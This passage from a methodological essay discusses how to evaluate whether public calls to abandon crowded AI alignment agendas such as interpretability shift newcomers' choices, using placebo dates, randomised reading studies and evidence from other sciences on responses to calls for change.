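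Testing a method on false events can expose serious problems. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, invented laws at random and estimated their effects on women's wages in real American data. Up to 45% of the invented laws had a "significant" effect, instead of the expected 5%, mainly because wages in one year resemble those in the next. One remedy they suggested was to compare the estimate for the real law with the estimates for the invented ones.

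The same check would work for the six-month comparisons of LessWrong posts. Each comparison needs six months of posts on either side of the supposed call, so the 19 months before Segerie's essay allow only seven false dates. If the real fall is larger than all seven false ones, the probability of that happening by chance is one in eight, so the evidence would be weak. To reach one in 20, the researcher would need 19 false dates, which require 31 months of earlier posts, going back to January 2021. Even the one-in-20 figure would overstate the evidence, because false dates a month apart share most of their data.

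The number of comparison groups imposes a similar limit. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) had six comparison areas, so the smallest possible p-value was one in seven. Seven false dates lowered it to one in 14. According to *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024), small samples are an even bigger problem for false dates than for comparison units, because plausible dates usually fall within a short period.

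Researchers often mistakenly conclude that a method has passed a false-date test because the effect is significant at the real date but not at the false one. Suppose the real date gives a fall of nine points, with a 95% range from −17 to −1, and a false date gives a fall of three points, with a range from −11 to +5. Only the first fall is significant, but the difference between the two estimates is −6 points, with a range from about −17 to +5, so there is no good evidence that the real date was special. Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) describes this misreading as a common mistake with such tests.

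*A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) recommends an equivalence test instead. The researcher decides in advance the largest effect that would count as negligible, such as two points in either direction, and the method passes only if the data rule out a larger effect at the false date. With 120 fellows in a cohort, almost no method would pass, which fairly reflects how little such data can show.

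### Comparing people by exposure

Researchers can also compare people who were more and less likely to come across the essay. They need a measure of exposure that the essay could not have changed, such as how often applicants read LessWrong before it appeared. If interpretability's share fell more among weekly readers than among people who had never visited the site, the essay could be the reason. But weekly readers would also have seen more of the disappointing results and the replies to the essay, so the comparison would measure the effect of being on the forum at that time.

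The difference between the groups would also be smaller than the effect of reading the essay. If 60% of the weekly readers and 20% of the others had read it, and reading it lowered the chance of choosing interpretability by ten points, the groups would differ by four points.

Another design compares early and late applicants when a call is published halfway through an application round. Applicants who submitted their forms before that day could not have read it. Late applicants may also differ in other ways, but the same comparison in the previous round gives an estimate of that difference. If interpretability's share was two points lower among late applicants last year and six points lower this year, the estimated effect is −4 points. With 1,100 early and 1,100 late applicants in each round, the smallest detectable effect is 7.7 points, so this design works only for a persuasive call. It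 also requires fellowships to record the date each applicant chose their streams.

### Following the same applicants

Tracking people who apply twice removes one major source of error, because a change in their choices can't come from a change in who applied. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants, or 567 people in the main analysis, had applied before.

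Tracking the same people also requires a smaller sample. Suppose that between two rounds 10% of these 567 people switch away from interpretability and 6% switch to it, a net fall of four percentage points. With that much switching, the smallest detectable net change is about 4.7 points. Two separate samples of 567 people each could detect only a change of 7.6 points or more, and each would need about 1,500 people to detect a change as small as the tracked group could.

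Returning applicants include many people whom MATS had rejected, because someone who got a place has less reason to apply again. A person who failed to get into an interpretability stream may try a less competitive one next time without having read any call to leave the field. A study could account for this by measuring how many returning applicants switch streams between two rounds with no call between them, then looking for an increase above that level when there is a call. MATS could not do this with the answers on its 2026 form, which recorded whether people had applied before but not when. In its analysis, MATS recommends recording each returning applicant's earlier cohort and result, and a study of calls would also need their earlier choice of streams.

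Researchers would also need a single measure of each applicant's preference, and the simplest is their first-choice stream. Counting everyone who applied to any interpretability stream would probably include most of the 82 people who applied to more than 20 streams, according to MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* Where the first choice is missing, the fraction of a person's applications that went to interpretability is a reasonable substitute, but MATS found that stronger applicants apply more widely, so the fraction partly reflects ability.

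### A randomised reading study

A stronger design assigns the essay at random. Introductory courses on AI safety are a natural setting, because participants have usually not yet chosen an agenda and expect the organisers to assign readings. The study could work as follows:

1. The course forms discussion groups of about ten people. Before the readings begin, every participant ranks a list of fellowship streams, as if each had a free place.
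2. A computer pairs groups that have the same facilitator or meet in the same month, and randomly picks one group in each pair to read the essay. The other group reads a neutral text of similar length, which describes the methods and results of the same agenda without giving advice.
3. Both groups discuss their text for an hour, using the same general questions. Facilitators don't give their own views on which agendas are crowded.
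4. At the end of the course, participants rank the streams again. They repeat the ranking when the next fellowship round opens, whether or not they plan to apply.
5. With the participants' permission, fellowships provide the streams they applied to over the following year. Whoever sorts the streams by agenda doesn't know which text anyone read.

The main result would be the difference between the two sets of groups in the percentage of participants who rank an interpretability stream first when the fellowship round opens. Applications would be a secondary result, since many participants will not apply. The neutral text could itself attract people to interpretability, so the rankings from before the readings serve as a check. If interest rises in the neutral groups, the difference overstates how many people the essay put off.

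If 30% of participants would otherwise choose interpretability and the essay lowers this by ten percentage points among those who read it, an ideal study would need about 330 people for each text. Because people who discuss a text together influence one another, a study with discussion groups would need more people. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, it would need about 480 for each text, in 48 groups of ten.

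**Leakage.** Some people who receive the essay won't read it, and some in the neutral groups will find it themselves. J-PAL's formula divides the smallest detectable effect by c − s, where c is the fraction of the essay groups who read the essay and s is the fraction of the neutral groups who do. The required sample therefore grows in proportion to 1/(c − s)². With a well-known essay, c might be 85% and s 25%, which makes the sample almost three times as large as it would be without leakage. If a fifth of participants also stop responding, the study needs about 3,300 people in total.

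Using an unpublished essay would halve that number to about 1,650 people, provided nobody in the neutral groups could have read it. The author could give the text to course organisers a few months early and publish it only after participants had made their final ranking. Assigning whole groups also limits leakage, since people talk mostly to others in their own group. The course would still have to close any shared chat channels for discussing the readings, or give each set of groups its own.

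The analysis should compare everyone assigned the essay with everyone assigned the neutral text, including people who skipped the reading. Dropping those who skipped it would bring back the self-selection that random assignment removed. If the groups differ by 8.5 points and 85% of the people assigned the essay read it, the effect on a reader is about ten points.

**Attrition.** Even a small share of non-respondents can bias the comparison, because an essay that criticises a popular agenda may lead some participants to give up on alignment research and stop responding. Suppose each text goes to 500 people and 450 respond. Interpretability is the first choice of 135 respondents in the neutral groups and 108 in the essay groups, or 30% and 24%. In the worst case, all 50 missing people in the essay groups chose interpretability and none of those in the neutral groups did. The shares would then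 be 27% in the neutral groups and 32% in the essay groups, and the essay would seem to have attracted people to interpretability. The organisers should therefore spend money on tracing non-respondents, perhaps with a one-question form and a small payment, before recruiting more participants. They should also report how many people in each set of groups left the field entirely.

A study large enough to detect a ten-point effect would also change some participants' careers. A study using an unpublished essay would assign about 825 people to read it, and about 70 of them would pick a different agenda as a result. Nobody knows whether they would be better off or do more useful work. The study would need participants' consent, even though course organisers already influence careers through the readings they choose, usually without measuring the effect.

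Participants should learn at the start that different groups will get different readings about research priorities and that the researchers will ask about their later choices, but they don't need to know which text is being studied. They should be able to refuse without losing their place on the course, and an ethics board should review the plan. Everyone should receive both texts, along with the best published reply to the essay, as soon as they have made their final ranking and before fellowship applications close, so that they can still change their applications. The applications would then no longer give a clean measure of the essay's effect, but this is acceptable because the ranking is the main result.

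An encouragement design would withhold even less. Every group would have the essay on its optional reading list, but half the groups would be required to read it. If 35% of the people in the other groups read it anyway, c − s falls to 50%, and the study would need about 4,800 people. For an essay that is already public, this design may be worth the larger sample.

The study would measure whether an argument persuades newcomers who have to read it, but not the published call's effects on mentors and funders. If reading the essay makes a newcomer ten percentage points less likely to choose interpretability first, and 40% of newcomers read it once published, interpretability's share of first choices should fall by about four points, provided that ordinary readers respond as the participants did.

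### What to register before publishing a call

The author of a call can make a later evaluation much stronger by registering a prediction in advance, on a public site that records the date. Lopez Bernal and colleagues describe stating the expected form of an effect beforehand as an essential step that researchers often omit. Otherwise an evaluator can try different measures, definitions and rounds until one combination gives the desired result. The registration should contain:

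- **The agenda.** A definition, with a decision on at least ten borderline projects. An author who wants people to change methods should define the methods instead of the topic.
- **The audience.** Whom the call addresses, and whom it exempts, such as people who are unusually well suited to the agenda.
- **The prediction.** The expected change in a count or a share, the first round in which it should appear, and whether it should be sudden, gradual or temporary.
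- **The data.** Which fellowships, courses or surveys will supply the figures, with their written agreement to keep the same questions and categories. At least one round of answers should exist before publication.
- **The comparison.** Which people outside the call's audience will show the background trend, and how the analysis will treat very small agendas.
- **The rival causes.** Any grants, jobs, tools or results that the author already knows are coming, and the direction in which each would push newcomers.
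- **The analysis.** The code, the false dates, the smallest detectable change, and the name of someone other than the author who will run it.

An author could also choose the publication date at random. False-date tests are easiest to interpret if the event was equally likely to fall on any of the dates considered. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* assumes this to turn an informal check into a formal one. Real calls don't meet this assumption, since people publish when they are frustrated or when new results arrive. But if an author picked one of 20 consecutive weeks at random, the probability that newcomers' preferences would change most after that week by luck would be one in 20.

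The registration should specify what result would count as failure. For a call to leave interpretability, the author might predict that the share of first-time applicants who put interpretability first will be at least five points below the comparison forecast in the next two rounds. If the data rule out a share more than two points below the forecast, newcomers did not heed the call as much as its author expected. If the plausible range runs from eight points below the forecast to three points above it, the study was too small to tell.

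## How other sciences have measured responses to calls for change

Other sciences have had longer than alignment to study how researchers respond to calls for change. Some studies measure responses to an appeal, and others measure responses to funding or to the death of a leading scientist. Most cover established scientists, who have more to lose by changing direction than newcomers do.

### The statement on p-values

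The American Statistical Association published a statement in March 2016 with six principles for using p-values properly. A p-value is the chance of getting an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05. One principle is that researchers should not base a conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

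Matthews (2026), a statistician who has covered the dispute for 30 years, reports more than 8,000 citations and 850,000 views for the statement. Those figures show that people knew about it, as votes and comments do for a LessWrong essay. When he looked for effects a year after the statement came out, he found plenty of press coverage but no obvious change in practice.

In *Trends in null hypothesis significance testing*, Emmert-Streib (2024) searched Web of Science for articles that mention p-values, statistical significance, null hypotheses or hypothesis testing, and calculated their share of all research articles in each year from 2010 to 2022. He fitted one line to the six years before 2016 and another to the six years after. The share was already rising before the 2016 statement, and rose 2.5 times as fast afterwards. The change was small in absolute terms, about 0.16 percentage points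 between the earlier and later years.

This count can't show whether researchers followed the ASA's appeal, although it seems to suggest that the appeal backfired. The ASA had not asked anyone to stop using p-values, so a researcher who followed all six principles could still report one and be counted. An article criticizing p-values would be counted too. Counting interpretability papers to measure the response to the DeepMind essay has the same problem.

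The study also has no unaffected group to compare against. Emmert-Streib's breakdown by field is a partial substitute, since statisticians were probably the most likely to have read the statement. The share of these articles in statistics was roughly flat before and after 2016. Medicine was the only field where both the number and the share grew significantly faster after 2016. That could mean that people who read the statement held back, but the later years also include the COVID-19 pandemic, which brought a flood of clinical papers.

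Emmert-Streib also ran a test that picks the most likely year of change without using the statement's date. It found significant changes in 24 of 40 series, 20 of them around 2016. This is weak evidence of a response to the statement, because all 24 have the same p-value, 0.0228, which is exactly what a perfectly straight line over 13 years gives. For such a line, the test places the "change" in the middle of the series, which is 2016. The test would be just as misleading for a growing agenda. Applied to a steady rise from 2019 to 2026, it would pick 2023, the year of Segerie's essay.

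The share of articles in the journal PLOS ONE mentioning these terms had been falling since 2010, and after 2016 it fell only a little more than half as fast. Viewed without the earlier years, the decline after 2016 could easily be mistaken for compliance.

Another difficulty is that the ASA's message kept changing. Matthews describes a 2019 editorial, co-written by the ASA's executive director, that urged researchers to stop using the concept of statistical significance. In 2021 an ASA task force concluded that significance tests are valuable when properly applied and interpreted. A scientist who carefully used such tests in 2022 was therefore following the task force but ignoring the editorial. Newcomers to alignment get similarly conflicting advice, because Segerie recommended many alternatives that Wentworth would probably call streetlighting.

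Matthews argued in 2017 that the American Statistical Association had put too much emphasis on what researchers should not do. The most widely cited recent proposal for dealing with p-values is to lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Citations don't show that anyone adopted the proposal, but it is specific enough that adoption would be easy to check. An evaluator could read a sample of papers and record which threshold each one used.

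### Editorial advice and reporting guidelines

In 2011 the Journal of Physiology and the British Journal of Pharmacology jointly published a series of editorials on how to report statistics. To check specific practices, Diong, Butler and colleagues (2018), in *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite editorial advice*, took a random sample of 202 papers published in the two journals before the series and 199 after it.

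They found no evidence of improvement. Among papers that described in words how much their data varied, 76% to 84% used the standard error of the mean. This measures uncertainty about an average and makes the data look less variable than they are. Between 90% and 96% of papers did not give exact p-values for their main analyses and follow-up tests. Only 2% to 4% of papers that plotted variability showed the raw data.

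This study is better evidence about the effect of an appeal than the count of p-values, although it also lacks a comparison group. Diong and colleagues recorded the practices that the editorials were meant to change, in the journals that had published the advice. Their samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. With about 200 papers from before the advice, 200 from after, and a starting rate of 80%, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 11 percentage points and would often miss a smaller one.

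The same design would suit the DeepMind essay. Reviewers could sample 200 interpretability papers from the year before December 2025 and 200 from 2027, and record whether each compares its method with a simple alternative. If half the earlier papers did so, the study could detect a change of about 14 percentage points. It would still need to separate the essay's effect from that of the disappointing results that preceded it.

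Evaluators would also have to decide how long to wait before measuring a response. RECORD, a checklist for reporting studies based on routine health data, came out on 6 October 2015. *Evaluation of reporting quality of cohort studies using real-world data* compared articles from 2013 to 2015 with articles from 2018 to 2021, allowing about two years between the periods for news of the checklist to spread and for papers to appear. The study's plan also included an interrupted time series.

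The alignment essays appeared too close together for such a gap. A two-year gap after Segerie's essay would end in August 2025, less than four months before the DeepMind essay. Wentworth's essay appeared during that gap, so later papers could reflect any of the three.

Comparison groups are also harder to find in a young field. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* compared ten reporting practices in Psychological Science with those in the Journal of Experimental Psychology: General from 2013 to 2015. The study also collected papers from Clinical Psychological Science, but dropped that journal from the comparison because it was very new and covered a different kind of work. Most alignment agendas would be unsuitable comparison groups for the same two reasons.

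Claude Shannon's one-page 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon," is closer in spirit to the alignment essays. Shannon, who founded information theory, warned that researchers in other fields were taking it up because it was fashionable, and urged people within the field to hold their own work to a higher standard.

Shannon's editorial could have become famous without anyone following its advice. A fall in the number of papers applying information theory to psychology or economics would be consistent with an effect, but scientific fashions also fade on their own. An evaluator could compare the fall with what happened to cybernetics, which was fashionable at the same time and attracted some of the same people. Testing whether information theorists themselves followed Shannon's advice to them would require a measure of quality, since they could have done so by publishing fewer, better papers on the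 same subject.

### Paying scientists to change topic

If asking has little visible effect, a funder can offer money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets scientists propose almost any biomedical project in its open competitions, but also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for a particular topic. Myers examined which scientists applied to which requests.

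Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of each request with each scientist's earlier papers. It gives two documents a high score if they share many topics, especially rare ones. The roughly 140,000 potential applicants formed more than 20 million scientist-request pairs. On average, a scientist had roughly a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to any given request.

Myers found that scientists mostly applied to requests close to what they already did. In eight versions of the analysis that put similarity and money on the same scale, an increase in similarity raised the chance of applying three to nine times as much as an equivalent increase in the money on offer. Being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

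Myers estimated that scientists would need about four times the expected grant money to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. In his example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, and one of average similarity would be a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Scientists would need the fourfold increase to move from the first kind of project to the second, which isn't a dramatic change of career.

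The comparison is fairly convincing because the same scientist could respond to many requests. Myers could see whether a person was more likely to apply when the topic was closer or the budget larger, which removes fixed differences between people, such as how often they apply for grants. He also had data on failed applications, so his results don't depend on what reviewers chose to fund.

However, NIH did not choose its topics at random. Staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps in the research they funded, which suggests that scientists liked these topics less than average. Congress also pressed for particular diseases, sometimes ones with good scientific opportunities. These influences could bias the estimate in opposite directions.

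Expected competition also discouraged applicants. In the versions of the analysis that included it, a standard increase in money made people more likely to apply, and a standard increase in the number of expected rivals made them less likely to apply by a slightly larger amount. This suggests another confounder for calls to leave crowded agendas, because a newcomer who learns how competitive interpretability streams are might apply elsewhere to improve their odds, whether or not they have read Segerie.

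Funding can also change how researchers describe their work more than what they do. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares EU and NIH programmes that tried to steer health research, using both project descriptions and the resulting publications. The programmes clearly reshaped the projects they funded, but had a more moderate effect on what those projects published. If the same happens in alignment, evaluators who rely on grant titles will overestimate how far researchers have moved, so they should also read the papers the grants funded.

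*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) reports that some American scientists changed their research focus to keep their access to funding as relations with China worsened. Asian scientists were more likely to do so, even if they had no direct collaborators in China. People can therefore respond to a change that was not aimed at them, so it is risky to assume that a call affects only its stated audience.

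### How work fares after a move

Scientists have good reason to be cautious about changing topics. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far scientists and inventors had moved from their previous work. The further they moved, the less impact the new work tended to have.

That pattern alone would not show that moving caused the penalty, because people may change topic when their research is already going badly. So Hill and colleagues also studied unexpected events, including the COVID-19 pandemic, that pushed researchers out of one area or pulled them into another. They found a substantial penalty in those cases too. Such events give better evidence because researchers don't choose when they happen, although they still choose whether to respond.

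The penalty supports Nanda's view that people overestimate how easily researchers can switch subfields. It also makes a call's effect harder to measure. An interpretability researcher who takes Wentworth's advice might produce less influential work for a few years, and a study that counts only highly cited papers would miss the switch.

The measure doesn't apply to a newcomer's first paper, because there is no earlier paper to measure its distance from. Newcomers still have skills that make some moves easier than others. Someone who has spent three months learning to edit a model's activations would lose some of the benefit of that work by moving to agent foundations, but much less than a researcher with ten papers on circuits would.

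### Who enters after a leading scientist dies

The death of a leading scientist can redirect a field without any appeal or payment. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used the same kind of text comparison as Myers to identify the subfields each scientist had recently worked in. They then compared publications in these subfields with those in matched subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

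After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the affected subfields. Azoulay and colleagues reported in the working-paper version that the number of articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average. Many of the additional authors had not previously worked in the subfield. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

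Scientists' deaths make a credible natural experiment because they are rarely related to a subfield's direction. About 41% of the scientists died suddenly, so their colleagues could not have prepared. The matched subfields account for general growth in biomedical research. They are also a cleaner comparison than other alignment agendas would be, because biomedical research is so large that outsiders can enter a subfield without noticeably reducing the number of researchers in any one comparison subfield.

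In Azoulay and colleagues' study, the prospect of challenging a leading figure seemed enough to deter outsiders. The study did not find that the stars had mainly used their influence over money or journals to keep outsiders out. However, fewer outsiders entered when the dead scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

This suggests that a leader's withdrawal could have the opposite effect to a leader's advice. When the DeepMind team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, some newcomers may have done the same, while others may have seen an opening for ideas the team had not favoured. The two responses could partly cancel out in a count of papers. An evaluator could separate them by checking whether new authors build on the team's earlier methods or bring different ones from elsewhere.

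The comparison has limits because Nanda and his colleagues still work in interpretability and supervise fellows. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. They could detect an average rise of 8.6% only by combining hundreds of deaths. In an agenda with 50 papers a year, that rise would be about four papers, less than the usual year-to-year variation.

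### Whether newcomers respond more

Newcomers should be easier to redirect than the people in most of these studies. The NIH applicants whom Myers studied had published about 17 papers as first or last author before applying, and that history accounted for much of the cost of redirecting them. Myers's fourfold figure is therefore probably much too high for newcomers with no papers.

In Myers's NIH data, 19.5% of applications responding to targeted requests came from "new investigators", compared with 25.9% in the open competitions. This direct evidence is the opposite of what one would expect if people early in their careers were especially willing to follow a funder's priorities.

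The two groups of projects differed, though. About 60% of the targeted applications involved human subjects, compared with 38% of the open ones, and a new laboratory may find such studies harder to run. NIH's new investigators are also very different from newcomers in the sense used here. The label covers scientists who have not yet won a major NIH grant, many of whom have spent years on one line of research.

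The common belief that older scientists resist new ideas also has little empirical support, according to Azoulay and colleagues, who cite three studies published between 1978 and 1995 that tested whether established scientists accept major new theories more slowly than novices. Accepting a theory is easier than changing one's own research to suit it, so established researchers may agree with a call for change and still keep working on the same problems.

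*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* reports that junior scientists face harder trade-offs because they have less funding to fall back on. The same is probably true of newcomers to alignment, who depend on mentors and small grants.

Alignment's rapid growth makes newcomers important even if they respond to calls for change no more than anyone else. If the technical workforce really doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least half of it had arrived within three years. If only 20% of those arrivals had chosen interpretability, compared with 40% of the people already there, interpretability's share of the field would have fallen to 30% with no established researcher changing direction. A science with few new entrants would shift much more slowly this way.

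Researchers could test whether newcomers respond more by comparing the topics of authors' first safety papers with the topics established authors chose in the same year. Both groups would have seen the same results and used the same tools. If a call mainly moved newcomers, the gap should widen after enough time for new papers to appear. A change in the supply of mentors could also widen it, so the comparison would work best among people who chose their own projects.
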